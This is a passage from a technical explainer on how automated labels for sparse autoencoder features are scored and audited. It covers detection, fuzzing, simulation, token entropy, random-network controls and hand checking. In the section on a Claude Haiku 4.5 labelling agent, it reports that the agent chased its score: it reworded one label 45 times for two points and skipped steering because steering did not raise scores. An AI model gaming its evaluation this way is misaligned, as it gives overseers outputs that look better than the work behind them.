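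The gap can be much larger for real features. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The label scored 90% on fuzzing and 43% on detection, which is worse than guessing. When "is needed" was marked in a sentence, the scorer correctly classified it as a verb of this kind. Without the marks, the scorer rejected that sentence and accepted others that also contain linking verbs but don't activate the feature. Such verbs occur in nearly all English text, so the label is almost no help in predicting which passages activate the feature.

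A label can also do well on fuzzing and badly on simulation. One label, for URLs with query parameters, scored 97% on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. A marked URL is easy to tell from other marked text, but predicting which part of the URL activates the feature is much harder.

The difficulty of fuzzing depends on which passages researchers mark wrongly. EleutherAI's first version put the wrong marks in passages that do activate the feature, so the scorer had to tell the right words from the words around them, and it almost always failed to spot the wrong marks. Neuronpedia puts the wrong marks in passages that don't activate the feature, so the scorer can identify them by topic alone.

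Chen found that the number of marks also reveals which passages are wrongly marked. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 Small, the wrongly marked passages had 3.6 marks on average and the others had 1.9. A rule that counted marks, and was given how many the wrong passages had, reached a balanced accuracy of 97% without using the label. The language models that did read the label reached 84%, which is less impressive given that the rule scored higher. When Chen removed the mark-count shortcut and reran one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, its score hardly changed, so the models were probably not all relying on it.

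### Embedding and surprisal

Paulo and colleagues also introduced two scores that don't require the scorer to answer questions. For the embedding score, a small model with 400 million parameters converts the label and each passage into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A program then ranks the passages by their similarity to the label.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. In the "stop" example, five active and five inactive passages make 25 pairs. If the inactive passages "the next bus stop" and "he had to stop" both ranked above two of the active ones, four pairs would be misordered and the AUROC would be 21/25, or 0.84. AUROC has the same weakness as balanced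 accuracy when features are rare, and it failed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

Embeddings mostly capture what a passage is about, which can have little to do with the feature. One label in Paulo and colleagues' tests described logical operators and conjunctions, including words for addition. A scorer using it could find the active word in "Plus my potato bread", and the label scored 0.73 on simulation. Its embedding score was 0.43, because a sentence about bread has little in common with a description of conjunctions. Another label, about words for movement and progression, showed the reverse pattern. It scored 0.74 on embedding because most of the active passages mentioned motion, but 0.04 on simulation because the scorer couldn't find the active tokens.

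Surprisal measures whether a label makes a passage easier to predict. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, reads the label and computes how probable the passage is. It then does the same with a fixed dummy label, "Various unrelated sentences". With $x$ for the passage, $z$ for the label and $z_0$ for the dummy, the label's value for that passage is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

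If the label makes "don't stop the music" twice as probable as the dummy label does, its value on that passage is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A good label should help more on active passages than on inactive ones, so the score is the AUROC from ranking the passages by this value. Paulo and colleagues thought the method could be improved, since it agreed least with their other scores.

### What scoring costs

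Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 passages. Their prices for 100,000 features were as follows.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | \$588 | \$5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | \$676 | \$6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | \$3,600 | \$31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | \$18,700 | \$219,100 |

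Embedding needs only about 4,000 tokens per feature and would cost around \$50 with a dedicated embedding model. The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Providers of the strongest closed models don't reveal these, so simulation with those models has to use the slower form, which costs roughly 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

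Even the cheap scores cost much more than writing the labels. Writing 100,000 labels costs \$20 (at \$200 per million), and checking them with detection costs nearly 30 times as much. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding first, to separate clearly bad labels from promising ones.

### Agreement with human ratings

To find out which scores match human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on 700 passages, with at least five passages per label. For each passage, the rater chose one of four options:

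1. The label is unrelated to the text.
2. The label is vaguely related to the text.
3. The label is incomplete, but what it describes is present in the text.
4. The label describes the activation of the tokens.

The researchers averaged these ratings for each label and compared them with the automatic scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. They also compared the automatic scores with each other on a separate set of 800 labels.

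| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, but its lead is uncertain. With only 81 labels, a measured correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value between about 0.43 and 0.72. The rating scale may also have favoured fuzzing and simulation, because its top option is about tokens and detection ignores which token is active. None of the scale's four options covers whether the label would also fit text on which the feature is silent. A rater could give the label "the word 'stop'" a high mark on every active passage even if it also fit such text, so agreement with these ratings is weak evidence that a score penalises labels that are too broad.

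There is also reason to doubt fuzzing in particular, because its scores can depend heavily on how a label is phrased. Van der Ben and colleagues had a model reword each label three times without changing its meaning, then scored all the versions on the same text. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences between features rather than from the rewording. The share was 0.82 in one subject model and 0.93 in the other for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for their version of fuzzing. They advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

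Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible. Detection and fuzzing are useful together because a label that names the right word but the wrong context tends to score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, as the label for linking verbs did.

### Scores in use in 2026

Detection and fuzzing are now the usual scoring methods, although an October 2025 survey by Feldhus and Kopf listed ten studies that used simulation and only one, by Paulo and colleagues, that used detection and fuzzing. That study came with the Delphi library, which *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the current standard for labelling features. SAEBench's interpretability score is a form of detection, and Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests run on a modified copy of Delphi's predecessor.

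The details vary between studies. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used detection, but computed an AUROC from how much more likely the scorer was to answer "yes" than "no", instead of counting the answers. It also included harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. These are more likely than random text to expose a label that is too broad. Van der Ben et al.'s version of simulation prompts for one number per passage, instead of one per token as in the original test. He et al. used none of these scores and relied mainly on whether texts written to fit a label activated the feature.

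None of the scores depends on how long or readable a label is. Paulo and colleagues think that shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to include length in future scores. Detection, fuzzing, simulation, embedding and surprisal test only where a feature is active. Intervention scoring, another method from Paulo and colleagues, changes the feature's activation and tests whether the label describes the effect on the model's output.

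A low score can also be hard to interpret, because the fault may lie with the label, the scorer or the feature itself. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, 2025) therefore proposes testing features directly from their activating examples, without writing a label first. This can show whether a feature's examples have something in common, but not whether a particular label describes the feature correctly.

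## Why a high score does not prove a label right

A high score shows that a label predicted a feature's activity on the passages in the test. Those passages are a small and unusual sample of all the text the label applies to, so a wrong label can score well. A label can also be correct and still describe something trivial, or something that many other features also do.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring labels

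*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 high-scoring labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew them at random from the roughly 1,700 labels, 0.6% of the total, that had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the label and on no other text.

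For each label they built two sets of test sentences. To find out whether the label was too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron fired on those words. To find out whether it was too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and threw out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

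Average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fit their labels. Recall was 0.50, so half of the text that made the neurons fire did not fit. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons got an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's labels were informative. But among these 300 labels, all of which had original simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). Correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak, so a label scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.2.

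One of the neurons, labelled "days of the week", fired on days that followed the word "on", but usually not on other days. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on words for big or major changes. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels that didn't cover all of their neuron's activity, and found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the label described. In most of the others, the neuron also fired on an unrelated but coherent group of texts, as a polysemantic neuron would.

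Some of the errors may come from the wording of the labels. The label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts, and more than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the vague phrase "related to". Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, are easier to apply and had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing labels.

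They also tested whether the neurons have the effects their labels imply. GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Suppose a researcher runs this sentence again but replaces a neuron's activation with its value in "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, places and several other concepts, changing whole groups of neurons together. They compared neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels with random neurons from the same layers. On most tasks, both groups had about the same effect. The labels did better than chance only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

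These findings are about the neurons of one model from 2019. Sparse autoencoder features are less polysemantic than neurons, so their labels should miss fewer activations. But the low precision comes from the test, and the same problem applies to features.

### Rare counterexamples

OpenAI scored each label on ten passages, five on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". All five of the strongest passages contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. It only makes a mistake if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages do, the probability of this is

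$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", this probability is $1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$. There is then a 99.5% chance that the test contains no counterexample, in which case the label can get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is false.

Using more random passages helps only to a limited extent. The table gives the probability that at least one counterexample appears among 5 random passages (as in OpenAI's test), 10 (SAEBench) or 100 (Paulo and colleagues' detection test).

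| Passages containing "2001" | 5 random passages | 10 random passages | 100 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A test needs about 3,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of including a phrase that occurs in one passage in a thousand. Even then the score would barely change, because one mistake in a detection test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages lowers the accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by generating test sentences from the label. About half of the sentences generated for "years 2000 and 2001" would contain "2001", and the label's precision would be near 50%.

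For the same reason, a label can score high while leaving out a condition, as with the broad "stop" label. If the strongest passages for the "days of the week" neuron all contain phrases like "on Wednesday", the label fits them even if the neuron responds only to days that follow "on". Five random passages will rarely reveal the omission, because they will rarely contain a day without "on" before it.

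Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness across many kinds of network. In one test, they doubled the number of inputs a correct description covers by adding random ones. With a natural sample of inputs, Pearson correlation gave the worse description a lower score for 99.9% of units. When half of the sample consisted of a unit's strongest inputs, as in OpenAI's test, the score fell for only 60%. Almost every metric gave the worse description a lower score for units active on more than a tenth of inputs. But metrics such as accuracy and AUROC could hardly distinguish the two descriptions for units that are rarely active, as sparse autoencoder features are trained to be.

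Tests on generated text have the opposite bias. A language model that writes text to fit the label "dogs" won't write about cats, so the test can't show that the feature also fires on cats. Huang and colleagues checked for such cases with their second set of sentences, which came from text that activates the neuron.

### One label for many features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that detection and similar scores compare a label with the activity of only one feature, a limit that better test passages would not remove. In the paper's example, a feature labelled "plural nouns" scores 0.95, and 100 other features have the same label. If they fire on overlapping text, all of them will score well. The paper also argues that choosing labels by score makes shared labels more likely, because a description that is true of the whole group scores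 well for each member.

Sometimes no better label exists. Kim and colleagues use the term "incoherent splitting" for cases where two features divide a concept without a clear boundary, for instance by each firing on an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Each feature looks coherent alone, and "mathematical terms" will score well for both. Someone has to compare the two features' examples side by side to detect the problem, and retrain the autoencoder to correct it.

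### Features from untrained networks

If high scores showed that researchers had found what a model learned, a model that had learned nothing should get low scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on several versions with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or randomised the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.

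Llama 3.1 70B then wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions scored relatively badly in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed in larger models.

In a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, so that the model couldn't recognise a word it had seen before. Scores fell almost to the level of guessing. The scores therefore depended on the same word always entering the model as the same vector, as it had in the random networks, even though those were untrained.

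A random network can preserve sparse structure in its input. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$. The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are nonzero, so an autoencoder can still find them. In small experiments, passing data through random non-linear layers also seemed to make it sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether their results come from the network preserving sparsity or increasing it.

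### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to yield simpler features, and they used token entropy to measure this. For each feature, they took the examples from which the explainer wrote the label and added up the feature's activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

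The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, which here is bits. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits. One that divides its activation equally among four tokens has 2 bits, and one that divides it equally among sixteen has 4.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, where researchers expect features to be more abstract. In the random networks, entropy was mostly lower and did not rise across layers. At every depth, their features tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

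The average scores do not show this difference. Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against score for individual features. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. The trained model had some features like that too, but it was the only one with features that had both high entropy and high scores. These features fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

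Entropy is a rough measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that fires on a random assortment of tokens has high entropy without being abstract, and the control with changing token vectors produced many such features. A compositional feature can also have an entropy of zero. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which fires on a single token but depends on recognising the mathematical context as well as the word.

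### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the subject model. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B. For each autoencoder, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features, then used each label to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures) for a version whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

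"Close" here means within about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to one another. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given concept's direction lying even that close to one of the roughly 74,000 random ones is effectively zero. They conclude that the autoencoder can't have learned the model's own directions, and that the interpretability score did not show this.

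This result supports only a limited conclusion, because the restriction applied only to the decoder's directions. The encoder, which decides when each feature fires, was trained as usual. These labels describe when a feature fires, so a label may correctly describe something the encoder learned even if the feature's direction is arbitrary. Freezing the encoder at random values instead left only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. Random activation patterns therefore did lower the scores, though some features with random patterns still got labels that scored fairly well.

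Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation rather than of sparse autoencoders in general. Their baselines also came close to the trained autoencoder on tests that don't involve labels, such as finding a single feature that predicts the topic of a text (0.69 against 0.72).

### When the simple label is correct

Researchers who replied to Heap and colleagues argued that the labels from random networks may simply be right. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that random networks still have single-token features, which are the easiest to label. If a feature fires only on "papers", the label "the word 'papers'" is correct and its high score is justified. The commenter also noted that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023. In that control, Bricken and colleagues found many single-token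 features in a one-layer model with random weights. They also found features they could not interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code. Heap and colleagues partly accept the argument, writing that a random network still performs basic computation, which the autoencoder may capture faithfully.

This is a good answer to the claim that the labels are meaningless, but it doesn't refute the criticism of average scores, because a high average doesn't show that a dictionary contains anything the model learned. Researchers who choose between two dictionaries by average score may pick the one with more single-token features.

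The labels were also less accurate than the reply suggests. Heap and colleagues printed nine sample features from the random networks, each with its three strongest examples. Each feature's three examples have the same active token, but only three of the nine labels contain it. One feature's strongest examples all activate on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the town of Starkville. The explainer described this feature as nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". The explainer had more than three examples, so the weaker ones may account for some of the odd wording. Still, this label would lead a reader to believe that an untrained network has a feature for ownership and authority.

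A simpler control is to test each feature with another feature's label. Chen did this for 49 features of GPT-2 Small, using passages cut so that a model could not guess the active token from its position. One commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the real labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So a score can depend almost entirely on the label if the test passages are well made.

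Passages are often poorly made, as the mark counts in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests showed. OpenAI's files have a similar flaw, because they list each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227 on average, which is higher than GPT-4's score when it had the labels but not this ordering. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats every such rule on the same passages and a shuffled label's score does not. Published comparisons may still be valid, since removing the cues from the test left the gap between dictionaries almost unchanged in the one published comparison of them that Chen could rescore. The shuffled-label test is also easy to pass, since the label "plural nouns" would easily beat a random label on any of the 101 features that share it.

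### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures, which fail in different circumstances, to find out whether the label or the feature is at fault.

Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough for a language model to write text that activates the feature. The model writes texts to fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. The score is $|2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1|$, which is 1 if the two sets of activations separate completely and 0 if they don't separate at all. For example, an AUROC of 0.84 gives a clarity of 0.68.

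To measure responsiveness and purity, the researchers sample natural texts from different levels of the feature's activation. A language model rates each text as expressing the label's concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the researchers discard the partial cases. Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity, and is high if texts that express the concept activate the feature more strongly than texts that don't. Purity is the average precision when the texts are ranked by activation, and it falls if texts that don't express the concept rank near the top.

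Faithfulness measures whether the feature influences what the model writes. The researchers set the feature to various strengths, let the model continue some random texts, and count how often the continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

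If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is $0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2$.

One feature in the paper responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in experience under one's belt, but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity is low because a model writing about belts will mostly write about clothing. The feature is coherent, but the label is too vague. Another feature's label captures its main concept, but purity is low because the feature also fires strongly on unrelated texts. Puri and colleagues conclude that this feature is polysemantic. A third reacts strongly to the word "each" and to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity.

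They also tested whether choosing labels by simulation score would avoid these faults. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the top-scoring 10% of labels with all the labels in their sample. The top-scoring labels were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features had higher average purity than neurons (0.69 versus 0.61) but lower average clarity (0.57 versus 0.67). Many features had low clarity with fairly high responsiveness and purity, the same pattern as the "belt" label. Clarity fell further, from 0.57 to 0.46, when the dictionary had about 65,000 features instead of 16,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder for the explainer to put into words.

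Relabelling can show how much of a low score is due to the label. For the smaller dictionary, Neuronpedia's labels had an average clarity of 0.43 and purity of 0.60. The researchers wrote new labels with a revised prompt, which raised these to 0.57 and 0.69. The dictionary was the same, so the improvement must have come from the labels.

The four measures also have weaknesses. They depend on a language model's ratings, and GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on only 79% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clear examples of a concept. Faithfulness doesn't capture features that suppress a concept.

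Low purity is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a feature is incoherent or that the label leaves out part of a coherent condition. Kim and colleagues' system has people distinguish these cases by reading the texts that activate the feature but don't fit the label. The category is "missed syntax" if the texts share a word part or grammatical ending that the label omits, and "missed context" if they share an omitted topic or tone. If they have nothing in common, the category is "noisy activation", and no change to the label will help.

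## Checking labels by hand

To find out what is wrong with a label, someone usually has to read the feature's examples and try the feature on new text. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. But inspecting a feature closely takes minutes, so researchers can only check a sample. Their findings depend on how they choose the features and the order in which they look at the evidence.

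### A spot check, step by step

The first step is to draw features at random from all those that are ever active. Choosing features with high scores or interesting labels makes a dictionary look better labelled than it is. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used labels to predict whether passages would activate features, and their pooled answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result shows only that people can use the best labels.

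The first features in the list aren't always a representative sample either. Gemma Scope 2 uses a training method called Matryoshka, which gives priority to low-numbered features, and *SAEVerbalizer* found that good labels cluster among them.

The checker then reads examples of the feature from every level of activation, with the label hidden. Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only the strongest examples, so they divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. A blinded annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. Strong activations fitted the annotator's interpretations more consistently than weak ones.

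Taking the same number of examples from equal intervals of activation strength still makes a label look too accurate, because most activations are weak and fall into the lowest intervals. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are strong enough for the name to fit. Ranking the activations by strength and taking the same number of examples from each tenth avoids the problem. A commenter replied that weak activations affect the model's predictions less, so a checker could reasonably give them less weight.

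Weak activations are also harder to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose took a test in which four of five passages activated the same feature and they had to pick out the fifth. Their accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing, and rose to 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. A checker who sees no pattern in the weak examples may therefore be missing one.

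Before looking at the label, the checker writes down a guess about what the feature responds to. Someone who has already read the label tends to look for what it describes in the examples and may overlook a different pattern. If the guess and the label disagree, the checker goes back to the examples to see which fits better.

These examples can't show that a label is too broad, because all of them activate the feature. The checker therefore writes new texts, some that fit the label and some that nearly fit it, and runs them through the model. For the label "the phrase 'so far'", three useful texts would be:

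- "It has gone well so far" should activate the feature if the label is right.
- "She lives so far away" tests whether the feature responds to the words themselves or only to their use for time.
- "It has gone well thus far" tests whether the label is too narrow.

Next, the checker steers the feature by setting its activation to a chosen strength while the model writes, then reads the text. This can reveal an output feature, whose label should describe what it makes the model say. If the activation is too strong, the model writes gibberish.

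Finally, the checker records a verdict and, if the label is bad, the type of fault. Bricken and colleagues' annotator scored each interpretation out of 14: up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the feature promotes, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't form a guess.

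A second checker, working separately, shows how far the verdicts depend on the person. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged 40 features without seeing the automatic scores or each other's answers. The researchers had chosen the features to cover different layers and low, middle and high scores. One task was to sort the features into three categories according to how their input pattern relates to their effect on the output. The two people agreed on 70% of the features. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

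$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.576, which implies that $p_e$ was about 29%.

### Fifty Delphi labels

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) checked Delphi's labels by hand to find out how they fail. They took the first 50 features from a dictionary of about 16,000 for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary comes from the original Gemma Scope release, which did not use Matryoshka training, so its features are probably in arbitrary order and the first 50 may be close to a random sample. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the labels, and people wrote a second label for each feature as a baseline.

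To pass, a label had to meet five criteria:

- It accounts for most of the feature's activations.
- It takes one or two brief sentences.
- It holds up against edge cases and weaker activations.
- Its scope has clear boundaries.
- It mentions any clear effect on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one criterion. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted them into four types.

| Fault | Labels | Example |
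|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow (a "sensitivity" failure) | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Output feature not recognised | 7 | A description of the input for a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing days and times, for a feature about times in formal event announcements |

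They attribute the labels that were too broad or too narrow to the explainer's reliance on top examples, since it doesn't examine weaker activations or texts on which the feature is inactive. The mistake about tokens ending in "u" arose instead because language models are poor at noticing spelling patterns from a handful of examples.

The 38% depends on what we expect a label to do. The three unclear labels were technically correct, and a label that misses a feature's effect on the output may still describe the text that activates it. Without these two groups, nine labels remain, or 18% of the sample. Only those nine might matter to someone predicting when a feature fires, but steering the model with a feature also requires knowing its effect.

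### An agent with a researcher's tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to correct these faults. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 and could call tools over many steps, much as a person uses Neuronpedia. The agent could read examples from any part of the activation range, look up the tokens a feature promotes, test new texts, steer the model and score a draft label.

The agent's most useful tool let it test a feature on four kinds of new text: texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ in only one element, and texts meant to prove its current label wrong. In one case, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether a feature responds to the word "video". The results showed that the feature is about recorded evidence, not videos in general. The agent also corrected a label from Delphi, which had attributed a feature's activity to the preposition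 "on" when the feature responds to nouns related to television.

Improvements like these did not raise the average score. Labelling each feature cost between \$0.39 and \$1.70, so labelling a million would cost at least \$390,000, compared with the \$200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for Delphi's method. Investigations used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and the agent lost track of its early findings. In several runs it reached a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. The agent did better when it had a tool for saving notes and reread them before giving its final answer.

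The agent also tried to raise its score rather than find the best description. For one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then reworded its label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without testing anything else. It rarely steered the model, because what it learned from steering did not raise detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's.

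### Why careful labels scored worse

To test whether the scores had a ceiling that both automatic methods had nearly reached, Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability experts label features with Neuronpedia's full set of tools, including steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored three labels for each of 27 features.

| Measure | Experts' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
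| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features on which the label scored best | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary overstates the difference by comparing the experts' detection score of 58% with the averages of 82% and 84% for the other two. The experts' average was 68%, which is still much lower.

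Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were more accurate but harder for the scorer to use. A feature's strongest examples often share a simple pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and less regular. A label that covers these weaker activations needs qualifications, which can confuse a scorer.

Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and the label scored 97.5% on detection. An expert had found that the feature also fires on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date". The expert's label covered all three phrases but scored 59%.

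The expert's label scored 38 points lower because of how the scorer handled its wording, not because it was less accurate. Every passage that contains "so far" fits both labels, and random text seldom contains "thus far" or "to date", so a scorer that applied the longer label correctly would have done about as well as with the short one. The extra phrases could hardly have raised the score, since Delphi's label was only 2.5 points below the maximum.

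A label can also describe something that the test doesn't measure. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the expert's label described this effect and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%. To use the expert's label, the scorer would have to work out from a passage what the subject model expects to come next.

Another possibility is that some of the experts' labels were worse, or badly phrased. The person who labelled 100 features for Paulo and colleagues did about as well as the best models, so human labels can score well. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, one expert's label described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. It scored 30.5% on detection, which is worse than guessing, so it seems to have led the scorer to the wrong passages. The researchers report that the label was accurate in manual testing. They also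 say the experts' labels are better by their five criteria, but this is weak evidence because the experts wrote the labels to meet those criteria. Blind ratings by people who had not written any of the labels would be more convincing.

The embedding score, which doesn't require a scorer to follow instructions, was nearly the same for all three kinds of label. This suggests that the experts' labels were at least on the right topic, and that the scorer caused much of the gap. But scorers often apply labels much as people do. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a labelling and prediction test on 30 features, and GPT-5 mini agreed with them on 97.3% of predictions. Agreement may be lower for labels with several conditions. Having people apply the experts' labels to the same passages would show whether the labels or the scorer caused the gap.

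EleutherAI warned in 2024 that people don't always write labels to maximise detection and fuzzing scores, and that the labels people find good may need different metrics. The "so far" example supports this. The study as a whole shows only that these scores are a poor way to compare careful human labels with Delphi's, not that the human labels are better.

The evidence for a ceiling is also weak, as Parkhamchuk and Payne acknowledge. They grouped the 27 features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for the five features where this share was at least half, and 76.7% for the five where it was below a tenth. Features that fire on many different tokens are therefore harder to label by any of these methods. But a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and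 the agent, so neither had reached the highest possible score.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

DECODE, a system that Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses a classifier to extend a small number of human judgements to a whole dictionary. Three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience each spent about two hours using it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they could read 20 examples from four levels of activation, the labels from three explainers, the labels' scores and a summary of what the labels had in common.

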